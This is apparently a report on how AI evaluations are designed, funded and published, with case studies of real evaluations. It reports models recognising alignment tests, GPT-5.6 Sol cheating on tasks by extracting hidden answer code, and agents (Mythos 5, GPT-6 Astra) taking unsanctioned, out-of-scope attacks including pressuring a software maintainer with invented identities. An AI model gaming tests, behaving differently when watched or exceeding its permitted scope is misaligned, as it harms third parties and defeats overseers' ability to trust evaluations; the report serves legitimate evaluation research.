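The evaluator may therefore have found some of the four flaws credited to its method merely by using a different style of test. The laboratory can check this directly for evaluation awareness by measuring it on new DeceptionBench items. If evaluation awareness falls sharply, the model had probably learned about the old items. If it stays high, the scenarios themselves probably look artificial, and the benchmark needs a different style as well as new items.

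### How private tests lose their value

Keeping test questions secret delays gaming but does not prevent it. Truong and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the full text of every question. The developer can log those questions, and they may end up in later training data.

Scores also leak information about hidden test items. A developer that can submit repeatedly may make a small change, keep it if the score rises and try another. After enough rounds, the model fits the hidden items even though nobody at the company has read them. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends limiting this by adding noise to the feedback developers receive. The tester can also hold back some items and run them only occasionally. If a model does much better on the regularly used items than on equally difficult reserved ones, the test has probably leaked.

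A developer or its model may also learn an evaluator's habits. Apollo Research ran its own internal alignment tests on Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. The model's reasoning often called the scenarios alignment tests and named organisations such as Apollo. The tests' purpose was evidently recognisable even though Apollo had kept them internal. Evaluators make their tests easier to recognise when they always use the same kind of dilemma or imaginary company.

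Evaluators can also game tests of their own skill. The agent in *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* eventually found all 50 known benchmark faults on a list, but its developers had repeatedly used that list to improve it. Its perfect result is therefore weak evidence of how many unfamiliar faults it would find.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented test already knew ten of the 50 flaws from an earlier round and found all ten. It would then have found 22 of the other 40 (55%). If the benchmark found four of the ten familiar flaws and 18 of the 40 new ones (45%), the evaluator's lead would be 10 points on new flaws, instead of 20 across all 50. A laboratory that reuses flaws should therefore report results on them separately.

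### Public design and private items

The great advantage of public tests is that outsiders can check them. Researchers found the faulty tasks and exploitable scorers described here and in earlier sections because they could read the items or the code. With a private test, readers have to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide any part of the process, including Chatbot Arena and firms with secret question sets. The operator of a test that looks open can still hide how it treats different developers.

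Truong and colleagues propose separating a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (what it should measure and the evidence that it does). They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, much as the organisers of the American SAT exam do. Of the AI tests they examine, Stanford publishes both for HELM, while Scale AI hides much of both for SEAL. A face-recognition test run by the American government's standards institute comes closer to their ideal, with secret data, published protocols and detailed public results.

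They also cite economic models of how people respond to an evaluation. A developer that doesn't know how much each part of a test will count has a reason to spread its effort across the parts. But secrecy is less useful when working towards a published target would really improve the model. For example, a developer that learns exactly which harmful requests a model should refuse may make the model safer as well as raise its score.

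Hiding the scoring rules prevents outsiders from checking them for loopholes. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a form of delayed publication. Testers would keep new items secret, replace a fixed share of them in each round and release the retired ones for inspection. They would also publish a digital fingerprint of the items in advance, so that outsiders could detect any later changes. Outsiders could then check the test, but they might find a fault only after a developer or regulator had relied on the score.

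The refreshed benchmark can work the same way. The laboratory can publish its specification and threshold rule before the experiment, give the items to an independent reviewer who checks the scorer, and release everything afterwards. The next round would then need new items.

### A simulation of private tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how private items affect the wider market. Three of its four researchers also worked on the proposal for private content and public design. Six simulated developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Each developer's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work.

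A benchmark score is a weighted total of these abilities, and user satisfaction is a total weighted by what customers need. The researchers measured the gap between the two. They represented the switch from public to private items mainly as a change in the benchmark's weights:

**change in score = sum of (ability × (private weight − public weight))**

When language models made the developers' decisions, switching all 13 benchmarks from public to private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three. When simple fixed rules made the decisions instead, the switch narrowed the gap on nine. The gap changed in the same direction in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

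Private items can make the distortion worse, as they do in the clinical reasoning benchmark. Its public version mainly rewards knowledge, while its private version gives more credit for reasoning. The simulated developers are stronger at reasoning because most benchmarks reward it, so they score higher on the private version, but their models are no more useful to the customers who need medical knowledge.

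Dave and colleagues also tested private items that kept the public weights. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. So the widening on the three benchmarks came from a change in what they measured, not from secrecy.

A simulation like this can show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions and which of them it depends on, but not how often real private tests have the same fault. The researchers chose the benchmark weights and the customers' needs, and when they considered only customers who care most about safety, the direction changed for four of the 13 benchmarks. They write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and describe it as a source of hypotheses.

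The hypothesis is still useful to anyone refreshing a benchmark. If the new items focus more on the kinds of behaviour in which the laboratory planted flaws, they will detect more flaws even if no model has memorised the old items. Some of the six detections credited to freshness would then come from a change in coverage. To check, the laboratory can mix the old and new items, have reviewers label the behaviour each one tests without knowing which set it came from, and compare the two sets before running either.

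## Who pays the evaluator, and what that does to the findings

In the invented test, the laboratory wants to know which method works, so the evaluator has no reason to bias its report. In practice, most evaluators depend on someone who would prefer a particular answer. That dependence can affect which problems they look for, how many they find and how much the public learns.

### Where the money and access come from

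A developer that pays for an evaluation usually also chooses the evaluator and agrees the scope. It can avoid an awkward subject without asking anyone to lie, for example by commissioning tests of hacking skills when its real worry is deception. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of the underlying mortgages.

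Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's work inside the company. In a statement quoted by CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it did so because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In December 2025, Faculty's parent, Accenture, formed a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. KPBS notes that the press releases about the evaluation did not mention this conflict of interest. Faculty may still report harshly, but Accenture probably stands to lose more than the evaluation fee if it does.

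METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it accepted none from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But it gets free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models, which METR acknowledged, in a disclosure quoted by KPBS, "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer could therefore punish a critical report by withholding access to its next model. METR also shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and people who worked on the evaluation in question have close relationships with company employees.

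Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told KPBS that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

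Donations make an evaluator less dependent on developers but give donors influence over what it studies. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and has since announced $71 million in commitments. Donors who worry most about losing control of AI will fund tests for that, and fewer people may look for biased advice or poor service to disabled users. Kalkar and colleagues similarly think the field concentrates on catastrophic risks at the expense of more common harms. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the work needed.

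Buyers have a better reason to want faults found, since they suffer the consequences. But they rarely have access to the developer's internal information, and each receives only part of an evaluation's benefit. Suppose the $424,000 benefit from the earlier calculation is split evenly among ten hospitals. Each would gain $42,400, so none would pay a $300,000 fee alone, although their combined gain would exceed it. If one hospital did pay, it could publish the report, which would benefit the other nine for free, or keep it private, in which case the public wouldn't learn what the evaluator found.

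Governments can solve that problem by paying for all evaluations, and they can compel access, but they may still look for the wrong things. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American government's standards institute regularly tested face-recognition systems but did not measure how results differed between demographic groups until 2019. Before then, it had missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem. Government bodies are also subject to changes in political direction, and salary limits make it harder for them to compete with AI companies for staff.

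### Reasons to exaggerate

An evaluator can also gain from alarming findings, which attract press coverage and lead worried donors and governments to spend more. It might present a rare failure as typical, or leave out how much prompting the failure took. Developers may not always object, because a model that seems dangerously good at hacking also seems powerful. METR's public profile rose after the Hugging Face investigation, which shows that the incentive exists but not that METR or anyone else has exaggerated.

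An evaluation firm that also sells other services may be biased toward finding more faults or fewer. It gains by finding many if it sells repairs for them, but it may prefer to find few if it sells general advice and wants to keep the client. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

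Selling training data creates a subtler conflict, because a model trained on a firm's answers may learn the style that the firm's own judges prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulates this with two imaginary companies, one played by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. Each judge favored the model trained on its own answers, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39.1% of the time.

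The researchers report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The judges disagreed in the direction one would expect from a conflict of interest, but the experiment cannot show which of them is biased, because nobody established which model was better. Human judges may behave differently.

Developers sometimes fund the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after it had published the benchmark, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and it held back some problems to check for this. Good tests are expensive and need funding, but a sponsor that can see the answers can learn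 which skills the test measures, which gives it an advantage over its competitors even if it never trains on them.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on how payment affects findings comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit reports from outside environmental auditors, whom the plants traditionally chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system with 473 plants over two years.

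The researchers and the state regulator chose about half of the plants at random, randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports agreed with these re-checks. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations or so, which shows that honest reports changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator knew. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment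 would achieve without the re-checks, or the re-checks without random assignment.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American test stations. Stations with more local competitors passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The study was observational, so other differences between areas could explain part of the pattern. Still, the findings suggest that having more evaluators could make AI evaluation worse if developers choose among them and want a clean report.

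The incentives in these cases closely resemble those of a developer that hires its own evaluator, but the practical conditions differ considerably. Pollution can be re-checked with an instrument and compared with a legal limit, whereas two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few dozen evaluators. Assignment would have to be random among qualified teams, because otherwise a biology specialist could be sent to look for deception. The plants also had no choice about being audited. In most places, an AI developer can still refuse if it dislikes the evaluator it draws, so voluntary random assignment may attract mainly developers with little to hide.

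### Who controls what gets published

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show that a contract can set limits, before testing starts, on what an evaluator may publish. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

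These terms protect Apollo's right to criticise more than readers' ability to check the criticism. They also leave OpenAI with considerable influence over what Apollo finds. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The American broadcaster NPR adds that if other employees approach the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

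The other contracts differ. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In December 2026 it was too early to judge how any of these terms affect the findings, because Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March.

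OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the developer fixes the problem before publication, readers may learn only that it used to exist. Assessors should therefore report when they found each problem, how severe it was at the time, and whether the faulty version was already in use.

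A developer's response can also change an evaluator's mind for poor reasons. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 cases in which one AI system had to justify a decision to another. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the rules required. After hearing an explanation that contained no new evidence, the auditing system switched from suspicion to approval in 12% of cases. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%. When there was no chance to respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%, so the reversals are better evidence than this comparison. People may react differently, but evaluators could adopt the same safeguard of recording their first verdict and requiring new evidence or a written reason to change it.

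### The staff dismissed from OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

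Balesni said that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. All three fired employees warned that their dismissal would make former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company did not publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside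 assessors, and it announced them the following month.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Either could make employees more cautious, because staff who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe. A developer could reduce the damage by giving employees written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the company review any dismissal involving such contact.

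### Remedies and their weak points

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Evaluators that adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues write that it also includes a rule that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. AEF-1 is voluntary, and in SecureBio's case it revealed the lack of time but did not prevent it. The shareholding rule also doesn't cover the employer's interests, so every member of Faculty's team could comply with it while Accenture earned money from Anthropic's products.

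A pooled fund would break the direct link between payer and evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate each contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 of Brundage and colleagues' limited audits, at up to $600,000 each. An independent non-profit would select and pay the evaluators, and would move them to a different developer after a set period.

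Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make the fees compulsory, because developers can stop paying into a voluntary fund. For example, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan, and a committee would compare prices only among the plans that were technically good enough. Developers could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

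The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. This removes the reason to please the developer, but a team that follows its plan and misses every flaw gets the same fee as one that finds them all. Kalkar and colleagues would have another body review the quality of past work and use the results when assigning new contracts. These reviews will help only if they go beyond checking the paperwork and measure how well evaluators detect flaws, for example with blind test cases. The fund also cannot give evaluators access, so an evaluator with a guaranteed income can still learn very little from a developer that refuses to share documents.

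Stronger publication rights would let the evaluator decide the final text, after giving the developer a fixed time to respond. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the developer and an oversight body, and giving the public a shorter statement of the result and its limits. They would also allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. A weakness of this system is that the public would see the least evidence, even though it has the least reason to trust anyone involved. Developers can also misuse a published result. Raji and colleagues note that the face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" under a civil liberties group's method, although this did not address the legal challenges to how it had collected people's photographs.

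Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. The people who understand a fault best could then not be hired to fix it, though they could still describe it and the evidence that would show it was fixed. The ban would have to cover parent companies and affiliates, and it would not stop staff from being lenient with a developer they hope to join. A waiting period before such moves would help, but in such a small field it could also discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

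### Paying for results

Paying evaluators for each confirmed finding encourages them to collect minor faults. Suppose an evaluator can spend a week either finding ten minor faults or running a search with a 30% chance of finding one serious fault. At $10,000 per confirmed finding, the evaluator would earn $100,000 from the minor faults but only $3,000 on average from the search. A serious fault would have to pay about $333,000 to make the two equally attractive. With that payment on offer, the evaluator would have a strong financial reason to argue that every minor fault was serious.

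The Gujarat scheme avoided this by paying auditors for accuracy, so they could earn a bonus by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. If AI evaluators were paid the same way, with a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they would tend to report what that team is likely to find and might leave out an unusual flaw that only they can see. Planted flaws are a better standard because the answer does not depend on another team's skill.

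A bounty can fail even when every finding is serious. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI companies must hire an auditor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a poor auditor, which never catches one. Companies know their auditor's quality before they decide whether to take safety precautions. Auditors and companies gradually copy their most successful peers.

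In the model, the government cannot directly tell good auditors from poor ones. In one version, it pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. In the other, it pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable fee, good auditor | Refundable fee, poor auditor |
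|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, a good auditor always earns less than a poor one. A larger bounty would help only while companies were unsafe no matter who audited them. With a bounty of 3 units, a good auditor of such companies would make a profit of 0.8 units. But the companies would learn to take precautions whenever they faced a good auditor, who would then catch no unsafe companies and lose 1 unit. Good auditors would leave the market, and the companies would become unsafe again.

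The refundable fee works when companies respond to audit quality, because it pays good auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. If poor auditors detect nothing, the fee only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 unit in the model. But when all companies are safe, poor auditors earn more than good ones, so auditing standards can slip until unsafe behaviour returns. A much higher fee would keep more auditors good, but it would also slow companies down when the risks are low. The benefit is also weaker with about 10 AI companies than with the 50 in the main model, and there are even fewer companies at the frontier.

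The government also has to discover what auditors missed, and for AI systems that evidence may arrive late or never. The model also leaves out false alarms. A real evaluator that could lose its fee for missing a flaw might protect itself by reporting flaws in every system, so the government would have to penalise false alarms as well.

Bova and colleagues' argument against bounties applies best to faults that companies can choose to avoid, such as skipping safety tests. Many flaws in AI models are unintended, and a developer cannot remove them just because a good evaluator is coming. A bounty for those flaws could keep paying good evaluators, though it would still attract trivial findings.

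### Measuring the effect of payment

Comparing published reports by who paid for them is a poor way to measure bias, because developers may commission reports on their safest products while donors fund work on the riskiest. Unpublished reports distort the comparison further. Suppose developers commission 40 evaluations and 20 of them find a serious problem. If the developers publish all 20 clean reports but only 5 of the others, 20% of the published reports will describe a serious problem, compared with 50% of all the evaluations.

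Random assignment avoids the first problem. The laboratory in the example could randomly divide its models between two groups of similar evaluators. A central fund would pay the first group. A client that wants clean reports would pay the second, negotiate the published text and decide whether to rehire each team. Every team would send a sealed copy of its findings to a third party before the client saw anything. The results might look like this.

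| | Fund pays | Client pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models examined | 25 | 25 |
| Flaws in the sealed reports | 16 | 14 |
| Flaws in the published reports | 15 | 8 |
| Clean models examined | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms in the published reports | 3 | 1 |

The client-paid teams found only two fewer flaws than the others but published seven fewer, so most of the gap in published flaws arose after testing. Stronger publication rights would help more here than better tools. If the sealed reports had differed as much as the published ones, the gap would have come from the search itself. The laboratory could then compare how many hours each group spent on each kind of risk to see whether the client-paid teams had avoided certain subjects. Exaggeration would show up as more false alarms, or as severity ratings that independent judges lower.

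Even a gap of 15 to 8 could be due to chance. Because the groups examined different models, the laboratory needs Fisher's exact test rather than McNemar's, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.088. The laboratory would need about 50 flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If one team of each kind examined every model, the laboratory could make a paired comparison, which needs fewer models but doesn't save the evaluators any time.

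With real developers, a regulator could start by requiring evaluators to register every engagement before it begins, stating the payer, the scope and the terms of publication. Evaluators would deposit their sealed findings at the end, even if the developer cancelled the work. A second team, paid by someone else, would re-examine a random sample of the models, including some that the first team passed. The regulator could then publish totals for each type of payer, without confidential details, to show how many confirmed problems were never made public.

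## What published evaluations show so far

The public record consists of the reports that evaluators and developers chose to release. No published study appears to have given evaluation organisations and a public benchmark the same models, with known faults, and compared what each found. *AuditBench* has a suitable design, but it compares tools rather than evaluators and benchmarks. The other evidence is a set of individual cases. For each one, a reader can ask what the evaluator found, which public test is a fair baseline, whether that test would have shown the problem, who confirmed the finding, and what decision changed.

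### Cheating that a score conceals

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, on a fixed set of software tasks. It reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

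The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

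A fair public baseline is Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 88.0. The score does not show whether a model cheats. Someone who ran the benchmark and read the transcripts might have noticed cheating, since researchers caught IQuest-Coder-V1 copying answers on SWE-bench. METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards, which a benchmark user would not have. METR's detection of cheating therefore adds to what the score shows, but it less clearly adds to what someone could learn by running the benchmark and reading the transcripts.

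OpenAI also acknowledged some cheating in its system card, according to Buntz, so METR's finding was probably more useful to the public than to OpenAI. In July, UK AISI reported that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least occasionally. It counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete a task as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 12.6%. The methods varied by model, and The Decoder notes that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest for searching the internet for solutions.

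METR was less successful at measuring what the model could do. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, likewise puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. There is no public sign that METR's report changed the release.

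### Code that passes its tests

The published evaluation closest to a controlled comparison examined a benchmark's scoring. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide which changes enter those projects, to review code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from five models; 265 patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

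The reviewers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

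The human patches serve the same purpose as the clean models in the invented test, and their false alarm rate is high. With only 47 of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50% under METR's figure but could be from 43% to 63%. METR acknowledges that its published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

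Some rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, which matters to every buyer. Only some buyers will care about the others, which were merely verbose or ignored the project's style. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human programmers, and that better prompting might fix many of the patches' problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

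The study provides less evidence on the opposite error, when the benchmark fails good code. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of the 31 failing patches, from 27 programming problems, found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

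METR's reviewers found problems that the public test missed in the same patches. But they needed only expertise, since the patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, so a software company could have its own programmers do the same review. METR reports no decision that changed as a result.

### Actions outside the permitted scope

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent works through a security challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project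 and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one left behind. The ten runs are therefore not independent, and "9 of 43" is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

A benchmark score would record only whether the agent solved the challenge. UK AISI's own evaluation did not reveal the behaviour either. Staff found it by reading through the runs after the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. A public cyber test could have exposed the same behaviour if someone had run it with internet access, disabled the filters and watched the network, but few benchmark users can get the filters disabled.

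Some of the actions are well confirmed. GitHub, which hosts the affected project, agreed that some broke its terms of service, and UK AISI planned a review by METR. A second tester reported similar cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

It is less clear how much the test itself contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI notes in its account of the test that the agents also had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the correct instructions. The main changes are to UK AISI's own practices. It is tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

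In September UK AISI tested for this behaviour in a simulation, again with the filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol each had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, they completed attacks in 14 and 3 runs respectively. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 0.006, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent.

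The 29.2% applies to a scenario in which Astra proposed an attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused permission. Astra still attacked occasionally when UK AISI stated that only listed local systems were in scope. According to UK AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

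OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both results could be correct, because the tests covered different situations. A firm that wants an office assistant should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, and one that runs long security tasks to UK AISI's. The disagreement suggests that an outside evaluator can add information simply by choosing different scenarios, but it does not show that a public benchmark would have missed the problem. It is not known, for example, whether the public Agentic Misalignment test would have ranked Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol.

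### Public tests at their ceiling

Once a model gets a perfect score on a public test, the test also can't distinguish it from more capable models. In its account of preparing Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

In December UK AISI reported results from a much harder test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This test is now close to its ceiling. It separates the two Astra models only by the time and money they needed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

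Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited the finding when it advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It also warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulated company had no human defenders, and one important Windows protection was turned off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

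Detecting the jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra probably didn't require an outside evaluator. OpenAI suspected that ExploitBench was contaminated, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent vulnerabilities, the kind of refreshed benchmark recommended in "How gamed benchmarks distort the comparison". Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this replacement.

Irregular, a commercial evaluator, found similar results in a private test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, though most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. The outside tests added evidence about whole networks and unfamiliar systems from organisations that were not selling the model.

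### Tests that changed a developer's plans

The best-documented case of outside review changing a developer's work involves gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI tried to retrain one to be dangerously capable in biology or cyberattacks, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to their recommendations, recorded which ones it adopted, and gave its reasons for declining the rest.

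These recommendations concerned how to run the tests, so they could not have come from a benchmark. The fair comparison is with a competent reader of the published paper, who might have spotted the same weaknesses, but only after the tests were over. The evidence that the changes were improvements comes from OpenAI, whose contracts also let it approve what assessors publish. OpenAI does not claim that the review altered the conclusion about the models' risk or the decision to release them.

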